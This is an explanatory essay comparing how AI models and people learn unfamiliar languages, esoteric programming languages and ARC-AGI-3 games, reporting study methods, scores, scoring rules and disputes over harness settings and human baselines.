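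The researchers also trained versions that each left out one kind of material. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered the score by 1.5 points, the example sentences by 7.3 and the dictionary entries by 8.4. The small effect of grammar agrees with Aycock and colleagues' result, but the test made it hard for grammar to help, because each prompt included only two passages, which a program had picked by matching strings of letters. A passage that shares letters with a sentence often won't explain the rule needed for that sentence.

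Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce reference translations, gave better results than reinforcement learning on the Romansh dialects used in training, scoring 60 against 52. But on Kachin, a language from Myanmar that neither version had trained on, the fine-tuned model scored 1.3, compared with 17.7 for the original model and 27.2 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had made the model more skilled at the dialects it trained on but much worse at using materials for a new language, which clearly illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and learning ability.

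### Harder sentences in Kanuri

Shaw and colleagues repeated the one-book experiment with Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak, mainly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Little Kanuri appears online, although Google Translate added the language in 2024. The researchers scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 and extracted 2,001 translated sentences from it. They also recruited a linguist who knew practically no Kanuri. He translated 102 sentences by breaking down the English, looking up each word in a dictionary and reading the relevant sections of the grammar.

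The test sentences were closer to what people need to translate, such as advice to wear gloves and safety glasses when using a grass cutter. Native speakers compared the fluency of each result with that of a native speaker's translation. They also translated the results back into English so an English speaker could judge whether the meaning had been preserved. In the table, 100% for fluency or accuracy would mean the judges had no preference for the native speaker's version.

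| Learner and materials | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and whole grammar | 17.7 | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and example sentences | 19.2 | 15% | 29% |
| Linguist, dictionary and whole grammar | 19.3 | 12% | 27% |

GPT-4.1 again did at least as well without the explanations, though the fluency and accuracy figures have standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The linguist and the model did about equally badly. For example, one sentence was advice to keep away from people who shout in public, and GPT-4.1's version came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

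The same model, given the same kind of material, scored 58 on Kalamang and less than 20 on Kanuri. The languages and books differ, but the difficulty of the test sentences probably explains much of the gap, because scores rose to between 27 and 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook. Matching a person on 50 easy Kalamang sentences therefore doesn't mean that the model or the person had learned the language well enough to use it.

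### Learning through conversation

Children learn their first language without a grammar book or a word list. Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues (2025), in *Talking with Oompa Loompas*, tried to test something closer to that experience by having models talk to a program that used only an invented language, Tinkatongue. When the model produced a valid sentence, the program answered *koro* and continued the conversation. Otherwise it answered *moko lira bani* and restarted the conversation. Each conversation had four sentences, two from each side.

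No model completed one within 100 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, producing valid sentences in about a third of its turns, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for GPT-4o-mini. These were small models even in 2025, so their failure is weak evidence of what models can do now.

It is also weak evidence about language learning, because Tinkatongue is a fixed list of 100 three-word sentences with no meanings and no grammar for forming new ones. With a vocabulary of 50 words, there would be 125,000 possible three-word sentences, and only one random guess in 1,250 would be valid. Turing's warning about yes-or-no teaching applies here, since a rejected sentence rules out almost nothing. People might fail too, but Swain and colleagues didn't test any.

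A better version would have a grammar, meanings and a situation to talk about, such as objects the learner could ask for. Testers could then check whether the learner could say something it had never heard.

### The same score from different learning

Tanzer and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored similarly after studying similar materials, but they may have learned quite different things. Suppose one learner has noticed that *-at* marks the object, while another has only seen *sorat* in a sentence about eating fish. Both can translate "the dog ate the fish", but only the first knows to add *-at* to an object that never appears with it in the materials.

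Aycock and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Flash a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, and asked which was the original. Even with the book, it did only about 7 percentage points better than without any materials, where they expected it to be close to guessing. It got almost every such question right in English. So the model could translate some Kalamang while knowing little about its word order. Tanzer didn't take this test, so nobody knows how much better he would have done.

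Someone who only needs a good translation has little reason to care how the translator learned. Learning from examples is also legitimate, since people learn languages largely that way. Shaw and colleagues' linguist got no better results from a full grammar than GPT-4.1 got from example sentences, so a reference grammar may be a poor way for anyone to learn to translate.

The difference matters when someone uses the score to predict how the system will learn something else. A system that depends on hundreds of worked examples may do badly with a new safety regulation or the documentation for an unfamiliar programming language, where explanations come first and examples may be scarce. A tester could find out which material learners depend on by giving some people and models only the examples and others only the explanations, then testing everyone on sentences that need word forms found in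 neither. Aycock and colleagues split the materials for models, but neither Tanzer nor the Kanuri linguist had to learn from only the examples or only the explanations.

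## Learning to program in an unfamiliar language

A programming language has far fewer rules than Kalamang, and a learner doesn't need a native speaker to check the results, because the interpreter, the software that runs a program, shows at once whether the program works. Picking up a programming language in days should therefore be one of the easier human-learning yardsticks to test. It is harder to decide what counts as having learned the language, because a learner with a computer can write software that generates the programs.

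### How quickly people learn

In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues taught Python to adults aged 18 to 35 who had never programmed. Each participant had ten 45-minute sessions on Codecademy's online course, seven and a half hours in total, and had to score at least 50% on each lesson's quiz before moving on. Afterwards they wrote a program to play rock-paper-scissors and answered 50 multiple-choice questions about Python.

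Among the 36 people in the analysis, the fastest went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. That is a much smaller spread than the factor of 100 between Sutskever's two students, but the final results varied more. Scores on the rock-paper-scissors program ranged from 1% to 92%, with an average of 57%. The faster learners also tended to write better programs, so they weren't just skimming the lessons.

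Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, was the best single predictor of a good program. Averaged over the three outcomes (speed, the program and the multiple-choice test), reasoning and working memory accounted for 34% of the differences between people, aptitude for foreign languages for 17% and skill with numbers for only 2%. The last two figures are uncertain because the statistical method added predictors one at a time and assigned any overlap to whichever came first. With 36 people, a slightly different group could have changed that order. On its own, skill with numbers predicted the quality of the program as well as language aptitude did, with a correlation of 0.54 for both.

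People who finish a course are also a selected group. According to *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, as many as half of the students who enrol in introductory programming courses worldwide drop out.

Prat and colleagues measured how people learn a first programming language, which mostly means learning to program. A novice has to learn what variables and loops are and how to break a task into steps small enough for a computer. Someone who already knows Python can use that knowledge in JavaScript and mainly has to learn new syntax. "In days" is a reasonable time frame for that person, but after seven and a half hours the average novice scored little more than half marks for programming a simple game.

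Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so the fair human comparison is an experienced programmer learning another language. The new language also has to be different enough from the ones already known. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested four languages, including Pyth, a compact relative of Python. Knowing Python helps with Pyth, and worked examples raised accuracy in it from 16.7% to 30.8%.

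### Five languages that nobody needs

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose languages with much less in common with Python. All five are esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes, puzzles or demonstrations:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the interpreter travels across it left, right, up or down.
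- Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays. The noun "cat" is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4.

This complete Brainfuck program repeats whatever the user types:

`,[.,]`

The first comma reads one character into the current cell. The brackets repeat the commands between them until that cell holds zero. The full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one, so the program ends when the input runs out.

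Adding two numbers is much harder. One model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters and adds the second to the first. If the input is 57, it prints the letter l, because the character codes for 5 and 7 are 53 and 55, which add up to 108, the code for l. A correct program has to turn characters into numbers, handle minus signs and multiple digits, and turn the answer back into characters, all without named variables.

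The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to classic algorithms. The researchers put 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language in the model's input and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11.2%, and no model solved anything above the easiest level. The highest score was for Befunge-98, after the model had seen the interpreter's output and revised its program up to five times.

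Sharma and Chopra report that adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Their table of individual results shows a gain of only 0.25 points, or five more solved problems out of 2,000 across 25 combinations of model and language.

An appendix lists three problems per language as the worked examples, and all of them are also test problems, although the main text says that the examples revealed no solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% in any language by copying the examples, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, which the interpreter rejected. They also say that Whitespace ignores visible characters, so the interpreter seems to have been stricter than the language. But the spaces in an English introduction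 would probably have spoiled the program anyway. Either way, the zero scores don't show that the models couldn't learn Whitespace's rules.

It is also unclear which models produced the scores. The May 2026 version attributes them to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, among others. The first version, which Sharma and Chopra posted in March, has the same scores as the May version, both for tests with worked examples and for tests without, but attributes the scores to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.

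### Rare or just difficult

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Companies also have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. That argument weakens once a benchmark becomes well known, because a good score then has some value.

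Low scores in Brainfuck may not show that models failed to learn it, because writing it would be laborious even for somebody who knew it perfectly. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce them to single-digit scores. But olympiad problems need clever ideas, and a model that can supply those may still be unable to write thousands of symbols without an error, as a Brainfuck program requires. Sharma and Chopra accept that settling the matter would take a purpose-built language, so that researchers could control its difficulty and its presence in training data.

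They also didn't test the models without documentation, which Shaw and colleagues did for Kalamang. Two thousand projects are plenty to learn Brainfuck's eight commands from, even though Python has far more projects. A model that solved a Brainfuck problem may therefore have already known the language.

### The same problems with a workspace

In June 2026 the group published a second study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). It used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. This time the study tested coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory, and the harnesses in this study let the agents edit files, type commands and run programs.

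Each agent went through the 80 problems of a language in a fixed order:

1. It fetched the next problem, having already received a short reference card for the language.
2. It wrote programs and ran them on its own test inputs as often as it liked.
3. It submitted a program, which the researchers ran on six secret tests. The agent learned only how the program had done, never the inputs or the expected outputs.
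4. After a pass or a third failed submission, it moved on and could not come back.

Files stayed in the workspace from one problem to the next. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
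| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

Two repeat runs of each test changed the scores by at most two problems. Whitespace, which no model could write in the first study, was the easiest of the four languages.

The pattern also counts against the rarity of a language as the main explanation. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many labelled projects on GitHub as Whitespace, but every agent did worse in Brainfuck than in Whitespace. Brainfuck stands out for how much bookkeeping it leaves to the programmer.

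GPT-5.4's rise from a few per cent to nearly 100% cannot be attributed to tools alone, because the second study also gave it more opportunity to learn. In the first study, a model started afresh on each problem and had at most five chances to correct its program. In the second, it had unlimited practice runs and kept what it had built for earlier problems. The second study was stricter in one respect, because it hid the expected outputs, which models in the first study could see when they revised a program.

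The six agents perform much more alike on familiar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, they all score between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 is only three points behind Opus 4.6 there, but 76 points behind it on the esoteric languages. This seems to show that agents with similar skill at familiar work can differ widely in their ability to learn. However, the six also rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests general work at a computer's command line, as they do on the esoteric languages. Some of the spread may therefore come from how well each agent uses a workspace rather than how well it learns a language.

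### Programs that write Brainfuck

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its directly written program was 1,884 characters long and failed. The model then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call this method metaprogramming, and they did not suggest it in their instructions.

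The generator keeps track of details that are easy to lose when writing by hand. Suppose the running total is in cell 7 and the pointer is at cell 3. To set the total to zero in Brainfuck, a programmer has to write `>>>>[-]` with the right number of arrows, and an extra pointer move anywhere earlier makes that number wrong. In Python, the agent can call a function to clear the total, and the function works out the arrows. Opus built similar functions for copying a cell, comparing two values, and storing a large number one digit per cell, and kept using them for the rest of the run.

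GPT-5.4 wrote a generator with much the same structure. For Whitespace, Opus wrote a generator before attempting the first problem, which makes sense because Whitespace code is invisible.

To test how much the generators mattered, the researchers told the two best agents to write the esoteric languages directly. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. Writing the generators in a language other than Python made little difference to GPT-5.4, which solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus did as well with JavaScript as with Python but solved only 55 with Rust.

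To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers also took away the shell, where the agents typed commands, so an agent could no longer write a script to try a program on many inputs at once. Losing the shell may explain some of the drop in scores. The lower scores of 27 and 29 problems are still several times the five that the best model solved in Brainfuck in the first study, so the strongest agents could evidently write a fair amount of Brainfuck directly.

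### Advice and working code

Weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. The researchers gave three of them a page or two of advice based on Opus's successful run. It told them to use Python as a compiler (a program that translates from one language into another), store numbers digit by digit, and test with zeros and negatives. In a further condition, the agents also received some of the helper code that the strong agents had written, without solutions to any of the problems. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 80:

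| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice hardly helped any of the agents. When given the code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus, but Haiku barely improved. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mid-level agents understood the idea but couldn't implement it.

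This resembles the Kalamang result, where explanations added little to examples. But example sentences only show a learner how the language works, and the learner still has to translate. The Brainfuck helper code already did the arithmetic and printed the numbers, which was much of the hard part. Sonnet's jump from 12 to 64 therefore shows that it could use the code, but not that it could learn what Opus had learned.

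The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64, even though the only helper code for that language was a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run programs any number of times.

More practice didn't make up for a missing method either. The researchers varied the limit on practice runs per problem from three to unlimited. Opus solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near zero at every limit. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet, so it didn't succeed simply by writing more.

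### Learning the language or avoiding it

An experienced Python programmer who has never seen Brainfuck might start with the reference card and the 80 problems, spend a morning losing count of arrows, and then write a small compiler that turns simple Python instructions into Brainfuck. She could solve nearly all the problems by the end of the week, but it would be unclear whether she had learned Brainfuck.

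There is a strong case that she has learned the language. She couldn't have written the compiler without knowing exactly what each command does, how to copy a cell without erasing it, and what happens when a cell goes past 255. A wrong belief about any of these would have produced broken programs. Most programmers would say that writing a compiler for a language takes a better understanding of it than writing a few programs by hand. Engineers often work in a similar way, using scripts to generate configuration files that would be tedious to type, and their employers don't object that they have avoided learning the format.

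On the other hand, a compiler is meant to let her stop thinking in Brainfuck. Once it works, nearly all the remaining problems are Python problems, and the best models already scored 100% in Python. Her score of almost 80 out of 80 then reflects one achievement, building the compiler, which the benchmark counts again for every problem it helps to solve. She might still be no better than a beginner at finding a mistake in a page of Brainfuck.

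The two sides disagree about which skill to measure, and a yardstick has to specify that first. Producing working Brainfuck programs is a different skill from reading and writing Brainfuck, and the June study tested the former. An employer with an unfamiliar in-house language usually cares most about getting working programs. Someone studying learning has a better reason to value that skill, because building a generator is evidence that the learner worked out the language's rules. The charge of avoidance is therefore mostly unfair to Opus and GPT-5.4, which built their own generators.

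When Sonnet had the helper code, it was closer to a programmer who writes in C every day and relies on a compiler to produce the machine code. Even if the programs run well, they don't show that the programmer has learned machine code.

A tester could measure the other skill with different tasks. The learner could predict what a stranger's program prints, repair a broken program, or write one within a strict length limit, which would rule out using 24,500 characters for an addition. The tester could also change a rule halfway through. If `+` began adding 2 to a cell, a learner who understood the generator could correct it in a few places, while one who had only borrowed it might not know which parts to change.

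### People on the same problems

In the abstract of the March version, Sharma and Chopra called EsoLang-Bench the first benchmark "designed to mimic human learning", meaning learning from documentation, interpreter feedback and experiment. By May they had dropped the phrase. It did not fit the main experiments, in which a model started every problem with no memory of the others, whereas a person who reached the eightieth problem would remember earlier ones. The June study, in which agents kept their files and built on earlier work, comes much closer to the original description.

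GPT-5.4 scored almost perfectly on the public problems, so newer models have almost no room to improve on them. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 secret problems on 1 November 2026 and more every six months, and said they might also add languages. New problems would guard against memorised answers but would not make Brainfuck itself any less familiar to the models.

Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues invented the languages in *CFLBENCH* so that models would not already know them. The 19 small languages share a vocabulary similar to assembly code but differ in how a program moves from one instruction to the next. A model gets a few examples and can run programs to see what they do. Two of the four tasks in each language mainly require generalising from the examples. In the other two, a model does better if it writes test programs to find out a rule, as a programmer might with an undocumented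 system at work.

None of this gives a human baseline for the esoteric languages. The closest is a check that Sharma and Chopra made on their own benchmark. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the interpreter and the documentation that the models received. They present this as evidence that the problems are solvable and make no claim about how a typical programmer would do. The check isn't perfect, since one of their printed sample solutions, in Shakespeare, contains the line "You are 72", which the reference card in the June study lists as invalid. Still, one person learned five strange languages from about a hundred lines of documentation each. If they had recorded the hours this took, it would have been a one-person baseline like Tanzer's for Kalamang.

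## Learning a new game by playing it

Learners were given a grammar book for Kalamang and a reference card for Brainfuck, but people often learn video games without such help. They press buttons, watch what happens, and work out the rules and sometimes the aim of the game. They have to produce the evidence as well as interpret it. Actions are therefore a natural unit for the study allowance, because each key press or click gives the learner one new observation.

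### Two hours of Atari

An earlier form of this test used games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a program called DQN had learned 49 of them from the picture and the score. It played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional games tester who provided the human scores practised each one for about two hours.

Atari 100k, a 2019 version of the test, brought programs' practice time much closer to the human tester's. A program gets 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames at 60 frames a second, which comes to about an hour and 50 minutes of play. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero did better than the human tester on about half of the 26 games.

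These programs started with random weights, so they had to learn nearly everything within the two hours, while the tester already knew what a ladder or a ball was. But their developers had years to adjust the learning method to the same public games. Adams and colleagues had ruled this out in their 2012 video-game scenario. The programs also learned directly from the score, so they never had to work out the goal. They did much worse when points were rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that a well-known forecasting question about general AI uses as a criterion.

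### A game with no stated aim

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. An in-house studio made 135 games for it, 110 of which are private. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Models learn from a short prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not what winning involves. Human testers got the same information.

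In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another applies paint. The player has to discover that the pattern in the top-left corner is a target to copy. The benchmark tests four abilities, which cd82 illustrates:

- **Exploration** is pressing the keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling** is turning those observations into a general rule, such as that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes.
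- **Goal-setting** is working out that the aim is to copy the pattern.
- **Planning and execution** is choosing a sequence of turns and pours, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

ARC Prize tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. The games rely on basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The studio also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This check is a rough, practical use of program length, which Chollet's formula also relies on.

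Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. In one game, ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, and the studio checked that a million random moves didn't beat them.

### How many people finished

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

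The studio tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

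ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the private ones, so the completion rate on the private games may well be lower.

### The scoring rule

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needed compared with people:

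$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h$ is the human baseline for the level and $a$ is the number of actions the model took. An unfinished level scores zero.

Suppose a level takes a person 10 actions and the model 100. The model's efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1%. A model that took 20 actions would score 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a system can't score much by trying everything until something works. In the official tests, the first model would score zero, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, or 50 actions here.

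Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the model finishes the first $k$ levels, its score for the game is:

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term caps the result at the weighted share of levels the model finished, so high efficiency on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The second term is the weighted average of the level scores. The benchmark score is the average result across all games.

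Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (the maximum) | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0% | 5 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model's score is (1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 15, or 27.7%. It finished four of the five levels and matched or beat the person on two of them. Without finishing the last level, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%.

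The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves, or imagine a thousand moves before making one, without adding to the count. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a learner needed, but not how much computation it took to use that experience.

### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median number of actions among people who completed the level. By then it had received nearly a million results on the public games, which had exposed two problems.

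One problem was luck. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice might put the smallest number of actions out of reach. The second-best player could have guessed right, in which case everybody who guessed wrong lost marks. The other problem was that no level could score more than 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100% overall. ARC Prize therefore raised the maximum for a level to 115%.

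The old baseline was also a strange definition of human performance. Suppose ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 actions. The old baseline is the second-best result, 12. The new one is the median, which is 20 because ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. The person who needed 20 actions would have scored 36% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize put the net effect on actual scores at only about half a percentage point. Such a small change isn't surprising for models, since they were finishing hardly any levels.

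Even the new baseline is higher than average human performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows ARC Prize's scores for some leading models in 2026. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own, and the last column shows results with settings that the model's developer provides.

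| Date | Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

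Most of the dates and later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last three scores with the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the models were failing. The models usually identified what a key did but didn't infer a rule for the whole game from it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target. Knowledge of other games sometimes made performance worse. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout, and models wasted many actions testing rules from Tetris, Frogger and other games.

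A player can also win a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the second required pushing objects and matching their shapes, and Opus kept applying the same theory until the run failed.

By September, models were much better at forming and using rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it wrote equations to describe reflections, and that ARC Prize attributes its lead to better logical reasoning.

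Some of the improvement could have come from training on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles of a particular kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that such training, intentional or not, helped models on its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly assumed that 3 meant green, as it does in ARC's files, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours.

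Outsiders can't rule out similar training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Such training would help less on the private games, because their rules overlap little with those of the public ones. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games might also have become better at learning new ones, at least in this format. The competition for outside teams shows what deliberate preparation can achieve. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, using a system that could run offline. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58%, though on only three private games.

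Skill at ARC's older puzzles does not guarantee success at the games either. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The older puzzles give the solver worked examples, so it never has to find its own evidence.

### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same model playing the same games, but the information it could retain from one move to the next differed.

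OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

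OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record became too long, it summarised the record instead of deleting the start, a technique called compaction. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder private games, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable, although some reports compared them.

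Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if any customer could use them and the tester reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that models from different companies would then play under somewhat different conditions.

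ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. These are ARC Prize's scores and approximate total costs for GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

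| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

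The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Reasoning effort makes little difference when the model can build on its earlier work, but a large difference when it has to reconstruct that work from notes.

Oddly, in the standard results, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately thinks more in its visible reply, which the harness then carries forward.

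Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's record depended on heavy prompt optimisation and on software that rival developers couldn't use. The first complaint doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and shortens long conversations but provides no strategy for the games. As for the second, Google's and Anthropic's best models have since scored above 97%, so the advantage wasn't unique to OpenAI.

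Researchers at Duke University built a custom harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. A harness like this may contain part of the solution, because its designers have worked out strategies that suit some of the games.

The better harness depends on the comparison. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that harness too. The gap has already narrowed for some models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the standard harness.

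### Fewer actions, more money

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it reports that this expectation was wrong.

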